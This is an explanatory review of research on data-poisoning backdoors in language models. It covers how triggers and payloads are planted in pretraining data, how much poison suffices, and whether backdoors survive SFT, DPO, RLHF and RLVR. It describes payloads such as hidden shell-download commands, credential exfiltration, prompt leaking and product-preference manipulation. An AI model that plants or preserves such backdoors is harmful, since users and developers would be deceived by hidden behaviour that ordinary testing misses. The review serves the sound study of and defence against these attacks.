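# Do backdoors planted by data poisoning survive post-training, and how much do they threaten frontier models?

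## What a poisoned backdoor is and what happens to a model after pretraining

A language model gets its behaviour from its training data, and the developer of a large model has read almost none of that data. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means adding chosen examples to the training data to change how the model behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input meets some condition. The condition is called the trigger, and what the model does in response is the payload. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, notes that developers train on text from all over the internet, including personal websites and blog posts, so anyone who publishes online may be writing training data.

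In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a harmless backdoor in Pythia, an open-source model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They continued its training on a mixture of normal documents and documents that switch from English to German just after a three-word Latin phrase. The phrase is the trigger and the German is the payload. The poisoned model continues an English text in English unless the prompt contains the phrase, in which case it switches to German. This makes a convenient test because a program can detect the switch and a model does not score better merely for being more capable.

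Many things besides odd phrases can be triggers. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list single tokens (the word fragments that models read), long templates, topics and even the language of the prompt, and suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions rather than one string. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used file paths containing a company's name as triggers, which can turn up in ordinary work. Their payload was a command that downloads and runs a script on the user's machine.

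Some poisoning involves no backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted three backdoors, but they also trained models to favour one product over another no matter who asks or how, which they call belief manipulation. It has no trigger, so it affects every user who raises the topic, and evidence about how long it lasts does not automatically apply to backdoors.

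### From street signs to web text

Backdoor attacks are older than chatbots. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a classifier of US street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it had a particular sticker on it. Their attacker controlled the whole training procedure, as an outside firm hired to train a network would. The backdoor survived when they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger reduced accuracy on the new task by 25% on average. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) then showed that an attacker who didn't control the training procedure could succeed more than 90% of the time with a small number of poisoned samples. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) poisoned 1% of a set of film reviews, and a trigger sentence then flipped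 the classifier's output about 95% of the time.

All of this assumed that the attacker had already got data into the training set, which is a large assumption when the set is a few thousand examples that somebody checked. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an outsider could do it with data collected from the web. Several large image datasets were lists of web addresses, some of which had lapsed, and an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two well-known datasets for $60. Text had a similar weakness, since Wikipedia takes its public snapshots on a predictable schedule and a vandal could time an edit to land just before one. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of this sort on a web-scale dataset. But language models need more text than anyone can vet, and developers now give those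 models tools and a command line, so both the opportunity for an attack and the possible damage have grown.

### The training stages and who supplies the data

After training on web data, a model goes through several more stages before it reaches users, and the data for each stage comes from different sources. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data for every stage along with the models.

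Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. The model learns to predict the next token, training on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. For Olmo 3, these tokens came from crawled web pages, academic PDFs, code from GitHub, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Software removes duplicates and low-quality pages, but what is left is still too much for any person to read. Anyone who can post a web page, or comment on one, could in principle add text to the training data.

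Ettinger and colleagues follow this with midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and with a shorter stage that trains the model to handle long documents. By their breakdown, roughly 57% of the midtraining mix is synthetic, meaning that a program or another model wrote or rewrote it, and another 27% is web pages. Some of the synthetic text is also based on material from Reddit and Wikipedia. Outsiders can therefore still have some influence on the training data after pretraining.

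Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it turns the raw model into an assistant or agent. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. It also teaches the model its chat template, the fixed layout that marks where a user's message ends and a reply begins. Staff, contractors and other models write these examples. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate a contractor, but they add that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than they have studied poisoning through the web.

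Next the developer trains the model on preferences between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains, often with an algorithm called PPO, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. With either method, a dishonest labeller could mark the worse answer as better whenever a trigger appears. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) treats SFT data and preference data as two separate points of attack, each with its own fraction of poisoned data. The labeller can also be a model. According to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), other models chose the better answers in the preference data for both Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, an earlier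 open training recipe, with GPT-4o as the only judge for Tulu 3. An attacker would then have to influence the judge or the prompts, because there are no human annotators to bribe.

The last stage in many current post-training recipes is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a task, and a program checks the result, for example whether a shell command did what the task required. There are no written answers to tamper with, so an attacker would have to corrupt the tasks or the checker.

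Most work on pretraining attacks assumes that the attacker can poison pretraining data but not post-training data. Hu and colleagues limit the attacker to the web corpus because developers usually curate post-training data in private. Zhang and colleagues concede that an attack with access to post-training data would be more potent, but consider it less practical because companies often check those datasets by hand. The attacker therefore has to plant a backdoor during pretraining that will survive post-training, and doesn't know what data, methods or chat template the developer will use.

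(Other routes exist for people who customise models that someone else built. Li and colleagues describe attackers who edit a model's weights directly, or who share a poisoned adapter, a small add-on file of weights that other users download and merge. These are attacks on the supply of models more than on training data.)

### How researchers measure a backdoor

Souly and colleagues score the German backdoor with three numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of prompts containing the trigger on which the model switches language. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which it does not switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts containing a similar but different phrase on which it does not switch, and it measures how precisely the model has learned the condition. ASR means little on its own, because a model that answered every prompt in German would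 have a perfect ASR and its developer would quickly notice. Some papers report the inverse of clean accuracy, which is how often the payload appears on clean prompts. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 2% of the SFT data gave an ASR above 90%, while the payload appeared on close to 0% of clean prompts.

When the payload is gibberish, researchers usually measure perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is under a language model. Zhang and colleagues count a reply as gibberish when its perplexity exceeds 100, which means the average token had a probability below 1%. Souly and colleagues instead measure how much the trigger raises perplexity and count a rise of more than 50 as a success, so the two scales can't be converted into each other.

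The amount of poison can also be measured in two ways, and confusing them greatly changes how serious the threat appears. The poison rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned, and the absolute count is the number of poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues mostly used a rate of 0.1%. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which has 5.9 trillion tokens, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, a lot of text for an attacker to plant. The 250 documents that sufficed in the main experiment of Souly and colleagues hold about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest, and it would be about 0.000007% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. Growing datasets protect large models if an attack's success depends on the rate, but not if it depends on the count.

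Persistence is how well a backdoor still works after further training on clean data. One way to measure it is retention, the poison's effect after post-training divided by its effect before. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for a simple example, although its poison shifts a preference between two companies and has no trigger. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred the attacker's company in 55.3% of comparisons when clean and 73.9% when poisoned, an effect of 18.6 percentage points. After SFT, the gap between the poisoned model and its clean twin was 7.4 points, so retention was 7.4 divided by 18.6, or about 40%. For the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the effect fell from 19.0 points to 2.6, so retention was about 14%. The clean twin's result is subtracted because even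 an unpoisoned model leaned slightly towards the attacker's company.

Retention does not work as a measure when the backdoor's effect is hard to see before post-training. A pretrained model has not yet learned the chat template, and Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor hardly showed until SFT trained the model on the template. A retention ratio computed from those numbers would be far above 100%, and would reflect the model learning the template more than the backdoor surviving. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing poisoned and clean models only after both have gone through post-training, and they call an attack persistent if the difference is measurable. This is a low bar, so a shift of a few points counts as persistent, as does a payload that appears nearly every time.

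### Why ordinary testing does not find it

A developer normally tests a model on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and on a range of prompts meant to bring out bad behaviour. These tests won't reveal a well-made backdoor unless one of the prompts contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues ran a poisoned Pythia model and its clean counterpart through eight standard benchmarks, and the scores differed by no more than one percentage point on any of them. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Gu and colleagues deliberately designed their backdoored street-sign network to do well on ordinary tests, because they assumed a customer would reject any network that did badly on a private test set.

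A tester is also unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. Three words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 make 125 trillion possible phrases, and if near-trigger accuracy is high, a close guess reveals no more than a wild one. Souly and colleagues saw near-trigger accuracy dip right after poisoning, so that some similar phrases also triggered German output. It recovered quickly as they continued training on clean data, which helps the attacker by leaving fewer similar phrases that might expose the backdoor. A tester could come across triggers like the file paths of Hu and colleagues by accident, but only by testing the model in the sort of environment where such paths occur.

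### Planting, survival and harm

The threat from a poisoned backdoor depends on whether an attacker can plant it at all, whether it survives post-training, and whether it does serious harm if it survives. An experiment can settle one of these questions without settling the others, so showing that poisoning works doesn't by itself show that it is dangerous.

Souly and colleagues mainly study how backdoors are planted. They write that they do not demonstrate an end-to-end attack, because they have not shown that a backdoor lasts through realistic post-training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), studied whether backdoors survive post-training, but they planted the backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have that kind of access.

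The harm a backdoor can do depends on whether its trigger reaches the deployed model and what damage the model is in a position to do. Neither kind of experiment measures these. The attacker has to get the trigger to the model, unless users supply it unknowingly. Gibberish from a chatbot is mostly a nuisance, and Zhang and colleagues even suggest that publishers could use it to stop models from using their pages. A shell command from an agent with access to someone's files is far more serious. Anthropic describes the payloads in its joint study with Souly and colleagues as low-stakes, and leaves open whether the same small number of documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code or drop its safety rules.

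The payloads that would worry a developer most may be the ones that clean training is most likely to disturb, because post-training contains plenty of practice at refusing harmful requests and probably none at replying sensibly to a meaningless string. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor that made models output gibberish survived post-training, but the one meant to make them comply with harmful requests did not.

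## Why training on clean data may leave a backdoor untouched

Training changes a model in response to its errors on the training examples. A backdoor causes errors only on prompts that contain the trigger, and clean post-training data contain no such prompts, so it isn't obvious why post-training should affect the backdoor. A very small classifier makes this argument exact and helps show where it fails for a language model.

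### A classifier with a separate trigger input

Suppose a model chooses between a normal answer and the payload. It computes a score, w + vt, and gives the payload with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w + vt)). The input t is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The weight v is how much the trigger raises the score, and w is the influence of everything else in the prompt. With w = −4 and v = 8, the probability of the payload is 1.8% on a clean prompt and 98.2% on a triggered one.

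Training moves each weight against its gradient, the rate at which the loss (the measure of error) rises with that weight. Let y be the correct label, 1 for the payload and 0 for the normal answer. With the standard cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the score is p − y. The score changes with v at the rate t, so the gradient on v is (p − y)t. On a clean prompt t is 0, so the gradient on v is also 0 however large the model's error is, and v is still exactly 8 after 10,000 clean steps.

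Training on examples that pair the trigger with the normal answer would remove the backdoor quickly. The gradient on v would start at 0.982. At a learning rate of 0.1, and with w fixed, about 50 such examples would bring v down to 4, where the model would have a 50% chance of producing the payload when the trigger is present. But the developer doesn't know the trigger, so they can't write those examples.

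Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, shrinks v even when the trigger is absent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents using a learning rate of 0.00005 and a weight decay of 0.01. At those values, each step multiplies v by 1 − 0.0000005. After 10,000 steps, v falls from 8 to 7.96 and, with w held at −4, the triggered probability falls from 98.2% to 98.1%. Halving v would take about 1.4 million steps. If the learning rate and weight decay were both ten times larger, 10,000 steps would reduce v to 4.85 and the triggered probability to 70%, so this part of the argument depends on the small values used in fine-tuning.

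### What changes when prompts share parameters

A language model processes a trigger's tokens through the same layers as all other tokens, so an update on a clean prompt also changes the output on a prompt containing the trigger. Zhan and colleagues calculate the size of this change for a single update.

Write θ for the list of all the model's parameters. Let B(θ) be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model gives the payload a high probability on triggered prompts, and let C(θ) be the ordinary loss on clean examples. Their gradients, b and c, are lists with one entry per parameter. For a small change Δθ in the parameters, calculus gives

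B(θ + Δθ) ≈ B(θ) + b·Δθ

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A training step on clean data is Δθ = −ηc, where η is the learning rate, and putting that into the formula gives

B(θ − ηc) ≈ B(θ) − η(b·c).

The dot product b·c is large when the two gradients are large and point in similar directions. If it is positive, a step of clean training lowers the backdoor loss and makes the backdoor stronger. If it is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step has no effect on the backdoor to first order. In the toy classifier, v contributes nothing to the dot product because its entry in c is zero, but w does contribute because both kinds of prompt use it.

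*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a more general version, which describes how training on one example changes the model's prediction for another. The change depends on how similar the two examples' gradients are and on the model's error on the training example, meaning its predicted probabilities minus the correct label. The toy's p − y is this same error when there are only two possible answers. In the paper's demonstration with handwritten digits, training on a 4 also pushes the predictions for similar-looking 9s towards 4, while the predictions for digits that look different hardly change.

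A rare trigger attached to a behaviour that post-training never exercises should last, because few clean examples have gradients that affect it. A backdoor whose trigger is added to a harmful request should fade. Apart from a few extra tokens, the prompt looks like thousands of prompts in the safety data, all of which have a refusal as the correct answer. Refusal is the opposite of the payload, so the dot product should be clearly negative. Zhang and colleagues saw this contrast between their gibberish and harmful-compliance backdoors. Triggers that occur in ordinary work, like the file paths of Hu and colleagues, carry an extra risk for the attacker, because the post-training data may include the trigger alongside normal behaviour, in which case training acts on it directly.

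### Measured gradients

Zhan and colleagues measured the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient, which they call gradient compatibility. Their trigger was a comment in a piece of code, and the payload was a command that sends a file of credentials to an outside server. Compatibility was −0.121, −0.079 and −0.135 in the three models they tested, which had 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters respectively. After 3,000 steps of SFT on clean coding tasks, the ASR had fallen from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. In the toy classifier, clean examples could reduce the ASR like this only by lowering w, because they don't change v.

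A backdoor is also more likely to survive SFT if the model has learned it firmly. Among versions of the model with compatibility close to zero, those with the weakest link between trigger and payload had an ASR of 23% after SFT, compared with up to 95% for those with the strongest. Backdoors with higher compatibility generally survived better too, though Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the two factors were only approximately independent in their experiments.

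When they continued SFT on the same data, the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR fell slowly from 20% to 17% and then levelled off at about 16%. When they then switched to new data, it fell to 2%. The model's error may explain the difference. A model that already fits its training examples makes small errors on them, which produce small updates, whereas new examples produce new errors. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new data, because that data consisted of failed attempts at tasks and the run was nearly four times as long.

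A rare trigger does not protect a backdoor if the clean training data closely matches the rest of the prompt. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small models to refuse to classify film reviews when a string of rare tokens was present, then fine-tuned them on clean reviews. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the ASR fell from 87% to 4%. This result is consistent with the prediction about rare triggers, because the clean data came from the same task that the attacker had poisoned and so matched the triggered prompts in everything except the trigger.

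Another of their results does not fit the formula. In one model the backdoor and clean gradients had a positive cosine similarity of 0.20, so clean training should have strengthened the backdoor, but its ASR fell from 100% to 70%. The mismatch may be because they measured similarity on the outputs of the model's last layer rather than across all its parameters. A trigger they optimised to raise the similarity to 0.60 kept its ASR of 100%. Zhan and colleagues could also make a backdoor more durable by adjusting the model before release. In both cases the attacker had the model's weights and could compute gradients, which someone who only posts text on the web can't do for the model being poisoned.

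The formula also describes only one small step, and gradients change as training goes on. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier theories assumed, without measuring it, that a fine-tuned model stays close enough to its starting point for this kind of approximation to hold. The assumption is more plausible for fine-tuning than for pretraining. In a worked example with a three-layer linear network, *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) shows that fine-tuning follows the first-order approximation while pretraining does not. The gradient argument is therefore less reliable when a developer continues pretraining on clean text, where backdoors also decay. The optimiser matters too, because the common Adam family scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a tiny but steady gradient can move a weight almost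 as far as a large one.

### Does a trigger have its own circuitry?

The toy classifier would be a better model of a real network if the network processed the trigger separately from everything else. According to *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), earlier work identified orthogonality as a key characteristic of backdoors, where the dot product of the backdoor and clean gradients is close to zero. Orthogonality would help a backdoor persist, but it is not a general rule, since Zhan and colleagues' models had negative values.

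The developers of Gaperon, a family of French-English models, planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining. A three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) copied the activity of single attention heads (components that move information between tokens) from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, to find which heads carried the trigger's effect. They did the same for ordinary text in each language. Three to six of the ten most important heads for the trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary text, far more than chance would produce. This suggests that the backdoor works partly by activating components the model already had for choosing its output language.

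Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found more separation in the 8-billion-parameter version. Early layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal, which crosses the middle layers in a form that a detector for French text mostly classifies as English. The last layer then turns the signal into French, much as it would when processing ordinary French text. This would make the toy about half right, since the trigger has a fairly separate detector but the output is shared. The evidence for separation is tentative, because Kulumba and colleagues could not find a stable direction for French in the middle layers to compare the signal with. Neither study fine-tuned the models to see which part fades. If clean training mostly disturbs the shared part, the detector could remain even after the payload stops appearing.

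### The penalty for moving away from the starting model

RLHF and DPO both include a term that penalizes the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the SFT model. Developers include it so that optimizing for reward doesn't erase the other things the model has learned. But if the SFT model contains a backdoor, the reference contains it too.

RLHF trains the model to maximise its reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. For any given prompt, the optimal model's odds of giving the payload instead of the normal answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(−d/β), where d is how much less reward the payload earns. Suppose the reference model gives the payload 98.2% of the time on a triggered prompt (odds of 55 to 1) and d is 1. The optimal model then still gives the payload 88% of the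 time if β is 0.5, but only 0.25% of the time if β is 0.1. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the odds stay at 55 to 1 whatever β is.

This protection applies only to prompts used in training, and clean training uses no triggered prompts. On triggered prompts, the penalty can preserve the backdoor only indirectly, by limiting how far the shared parameters move. DPO's β has a similar effect. Ren and Sutherland show that once the model separates good answers from bad ones better than the reference model does, a larger β can shrink further updates.

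Some evidence suggests that backdoors survive when a model stays close to its starting point. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports that ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a model stuck in a region where the backdoor loss is low, and that pushing the weights away from their starting values weakens the backdoor without hurting clean performance. The penalty in RLHF, however, applies to changes in output probabilities rather than weights. Cui and colleagues found that the ASR of one of their optimised backdoors fell to 67% after unrestricted fine-tuning on code and mathematics, but stayed at 100% when they froze part of the model or mixed in clean examples of the original task.

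The penalty does not guarantee that a backdoor survives. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean DPO and clean PPO both suppressed a backdoor even though the reference model contained it. When a backdoor does survive, the penalty may not be the reason. Zhan and colleagues' backdoors changed little during reinforcement learning, but their penalty coefficient was only 0.001. They also used a learning rate 100 times smaller than in SFT, which seems a more likely explanation.

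### Erasing a backdoor and suppressing it

A backdoor that no longer appears in tests may have been erased, or training may have suppressed it with a stronger tendency to do something else. In the toy classifier, suppose that before safety training w is 0 on harmful requests and v is 4, so the model complies half the time without the trigger and 98.2% of the time with it. Safety training on clean prompts then lowers w to −8. The model now complies with only 1.8% of triggered requests, and a test on a hundred prompts could miss the backdoor. But the backdoor is only suppressed, because v is still 4. The trigger still multiplies the odds of compliance by 55, and anything that raised w again would bring the backdoor back. Erasing the backdoor would mean reducing v to zero, so that the trigger made no difference.

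Researchers can't tell these apart by ASR alone, but they could with other tests. They know the trigger, so they can measure how much it raises the probability of the payload, even when the payload never appears, and compare the result with a clean twin of the model. They could also retrain both models on a few poisoned examples. If the backdoor appears sooner in the model that once had it than in the twin, some of it was still there. A third option is to check whether the internal trigger signal that Kulumba and colleagues traced is still present after the output has returned to normal.

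There is some reason to expect safety training in particular to suppress a backdoor without removing it. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work which found that whether a model answers safely depends largely on the first token it generates. If safety training mainly makes the model more likely to start with a refusal, it may leave much of what would have followed intact. A tester could supply the first few words of the payload and see whether the poisoned model continues it more readily than its clean twin. The comparison is needed because a compliant opening may draw harmful text out of an unpoisoned model too.

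*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* concludes that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without removing it. Its main evidence is that poisoned SFT data followed by a poisoned reward model produced a strong backdoor, although neither did so alone. But the backdoor was still active when PPO began, and the poisoned reward model then rewarded it. The experiment therefore shows that poisoned PPO can maintain a backdoor that clean PPO would have silenced, not that it can revive a dormant one. In another of the paper's pipelines, a clean DPO stage silenced the backdoor first, and a reward model trained on 5% poisoned preferences could not bring it back. This suggests that clean DPO either erased the backdoor or suppressed it too deeply for that amount of poison to reverse.

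## Experiments that plant the backdoor during pretraining

To find out whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives post-training, researchers have to pretrain a model on poisoned text, post-train it on clean data and then test the trigger. Pretraining is expensive, so few groups have done this, and their models are much smaller than commercial ones.

### Four aims, one of which failed

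Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from the dataset behind OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They replaced 0.1% of the tokens with poisoned text, scattered at random, and trained separate models for each of four attack aims. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant, using the chat templates of five existing models. None of these templates matched the one the new models would learn later.

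Post-training consisted of SFT and then DPO. Both stages used a set of helpful conversations and a set of safe replies to harmful requests.

The gibberish backdoor was the most successful. When the prompt contained the trigger, poisoned models replied with gibberish up to 100% of the time, even after both stages. Without the trigger, their replies had the same perplexity as those of clean models.

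A second backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which an attacker could use to steal a company's confidential instructions. Zhang and colleagues sampled up to ten replies, since an attacker can ask more than once, and measured how much of the prompt appeared in the reply that leaked the most. They compared this with a strong baseline, a handwritten request designed to extract the prompt from a clean model. The backdoor extracted more of the prompt than the handwritten request in the larger models, but less in the smallest one.

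Belief manipulation, which has no trigger, also persisted. The poisoned chats covered 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, and always favoured the attacker's choice. After post-training, the poisoned models preferred that choice more often than clean models did, even when it was factually wrong. The test questions were new but covered the same pairs, so the experiment shows that the preference survives rewording but doesn't show whether it spreads to other products.

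The jailbreak backdoor was meant to make models comply with harmful requests, but after post-training, the poisoned models gave unsafe replies to triggered requests no more often than clean models did. Zhang and colleagues found that the models couldn't reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request even before safety training. They therefore reject the explanation that safety training removed a working backdoor, which the gradient argument would suggest. The trigger did often make the poisoned models' replies incoherent. The researchers suggest that a jailbreak may need more poison or a more capable model.

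The failed jailbreak is therefore not evidence that post-training removes backdoors that conflict with it, since a model that had properly learned the jailbreak might have kept it. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is less certain than their other results, because they measured success rates only after post-training and give just a few sample outputs from before it.

The models were also undertrained. Each was trained on about 5% of the data used in a full OLMo run, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. This could explain why the gibberish backdoor worked but the jailbreak backdoor, which requires a coherent answer, failed.

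Zhang and colleagues looked for the lowest poison rate that works, but only for the backdoor that makes the model output gibberish. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor was still clearly effective after SFT and DPO at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion. They also tried 0.0001%, but don't claim clear persistence at that rate. Every model was trained on the same amount of data, so the experiment couldn't show whether the rate or the absolute amount of poison mattered.

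### Why 250 documents were enough

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and data, so the smallest model saw 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They trained each combination of model size and data amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each setup, for a total of 72 models.

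The payload was again gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, well above the threshold of 50 that counts as success. The backdoor did not work in any model with only 100. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although it trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

In Anthropic's published training curves for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, the trigger had little effect until the model had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The effect then grew steeply and levelled off after 200 to 300. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended just before the backdoor would have started to work. The smallest model needed slightly more, about 150 to 250 documents. "Near-constant" is therefore a fair description of the number needed, and the variation does not suggest that larger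 models are harder to poison.

To check that this wasn't specific to gibberish, Souly and colleagues tested their English-to-German backdoor in Pythia. They resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

They also poisoned checkpoints from about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through Pythia's training, using batches made up entirely of poison. All three reached a high ASR after four batches, so the amount of clean text a model had already seen made little difference. A formula they fitted to their Pythia results has no term for the size of the dataset:

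ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison, apparently counted in batches. The formula gives an ASR of 0.5% with no poison, 48% after two batches and 90% after four. Souly and colleagues warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

Four batches contain about 4,000 poisoned examples, far more than 250. Souly and colleagues suspect a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so packing a thousand examples into one update wastes most of them. An attacker whose documents are scattered across a web corpus would not have this problem.

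### Clean pretraining slowly weakens the backdoor

In the runs from scratch, the poison was spread throughout training, so the models trained on it until near the end. To find out what happens when the poison stops, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The ASR started near 100% and slowly fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but not in a simple way, since one model's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They tested only three mixtures and drew no conclusions about the cause.

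In another run, they added five batches of poison shortly before the end of Pythia's normal training and then completed the remaining steps on clean data. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training (from 1,000 to 2,000 steps, for example, or from 2,000 to 4,000) removes about the same number of percentage points.

These tests covered only a small part of the clean training that might follow an early attack. Pythia's full training takes 143,000 steps, and 1,700 steps is 1.2% of that. If all of an attacker's documents appeared in the first half of training, more than 70,000 clean steps would follow. Going from 1,000 steps to 70,000 takes about six doublings, and the experiments don't show whether the logarithmic trend continues that far.

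### Is the backdoor permanent?

The experiments don't show that 250 documents can compromise a model permanently. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test realistic post-training, and their Pythia backdoor weakened under clean pretraining alone. Press coverage focused on the small number of documents. Nolan (2025), writing in *Fortune*, reported that 250 documents could "secretly produce" a backdoor, and Harvey (2025), in *Poisoning AI Models Just Got Scarier*, called the study a bombshell.

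An appendix to their paper describes a small test of post-training on Pythia. They used German output as a stand-in for harmful behaviour, so they simulated safety training with 2,000 German questions answered in English. After 250 steps, the attack success rate was close to zero, whether or not they had first trained the model on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

This result fits the gradient argument. None of the examples contained the trigger, but all of them trained the model against the payload, which was answering in German. Elsewhere in the appendices, Souly and colleagues say that their pretraining attacks do not persist through post-training, but the test supports this only for training aimed directly at the payload. They measured only the ASR, so the backdoor may have been suppressed rather than erased.

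### An agent poisoned only in pretraining

Hu and colleagues used a more dangerous payload (a command that downloads and runs a script) and a fuller post-training pipeline. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, and turned them into agents that answer requests with shell commands. The results below are for their largest model (4 billion parameters); the attack succeeded less often on the smaller ones.

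All the post-training data was clean. SFT used about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about terminal commands and code. DPO used 9,369 pairs of replies chosen to teach safe behaviour. RLVR used 200 shell tasks and the GRPO algorithm, which has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest.

One trigger, which Hu and colleagues call an ordinary string, was any file path containing a particular company's name. The other was a rare string of unusual punctuation marks. An attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. In the tests, the second string appeared in a short block of context, such as a chat message or a log extract, attached to an unrelated task.

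Hu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of about 1,000 prompts. Their main measure is Pass@32, the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the malicious command. They also report Pass@1, the share of all answers that contained it. The table gives averages over three training runs for each trigger.

| Stage completed | Ordinary string, Pass@32 | Ordinary string, Pass@1 | Rare string, Pass@32 | Rare string, Pass@1 |
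|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| SFT | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| RLVR | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The runs behind these averages differed widely. After pretraining, one of the ordinary-string models already had a Pass@32 of 85.0%, while another had 1.3%. After RLVR, the rare-string models ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, and the ordinary-string models from 87.9% to 96.7%.

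Post-training clearly did not remove the ordinary-string backdoor, but DPO was a weak test of whether it could. DPO ran for only about 220 steps, at a learning rate 40 times smaller than in SFT, and its data was about safe conversation, not shell commands, so a large effect on the backdoor would have been surprising. RLVR was also short, at roughly 60 batches of tasks. The rare string's Pass@32 fell from 13.8% to 10.5% after RLVR, and the smaller models showed a similar drop, so the effect may be real.

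SFT was a much harder test, with about 11,000 steps and many examples of correct shell commands. The backdoor was still strong after SFT, but it's unknown how much SFT weakened it, because the model didn't know the chat template beforehand. Hu and colleagues also set weight decay to zero in SFT and DPO. In the toy classifier, weight decay is the only mechanism that would shrink an unused trigger weight.

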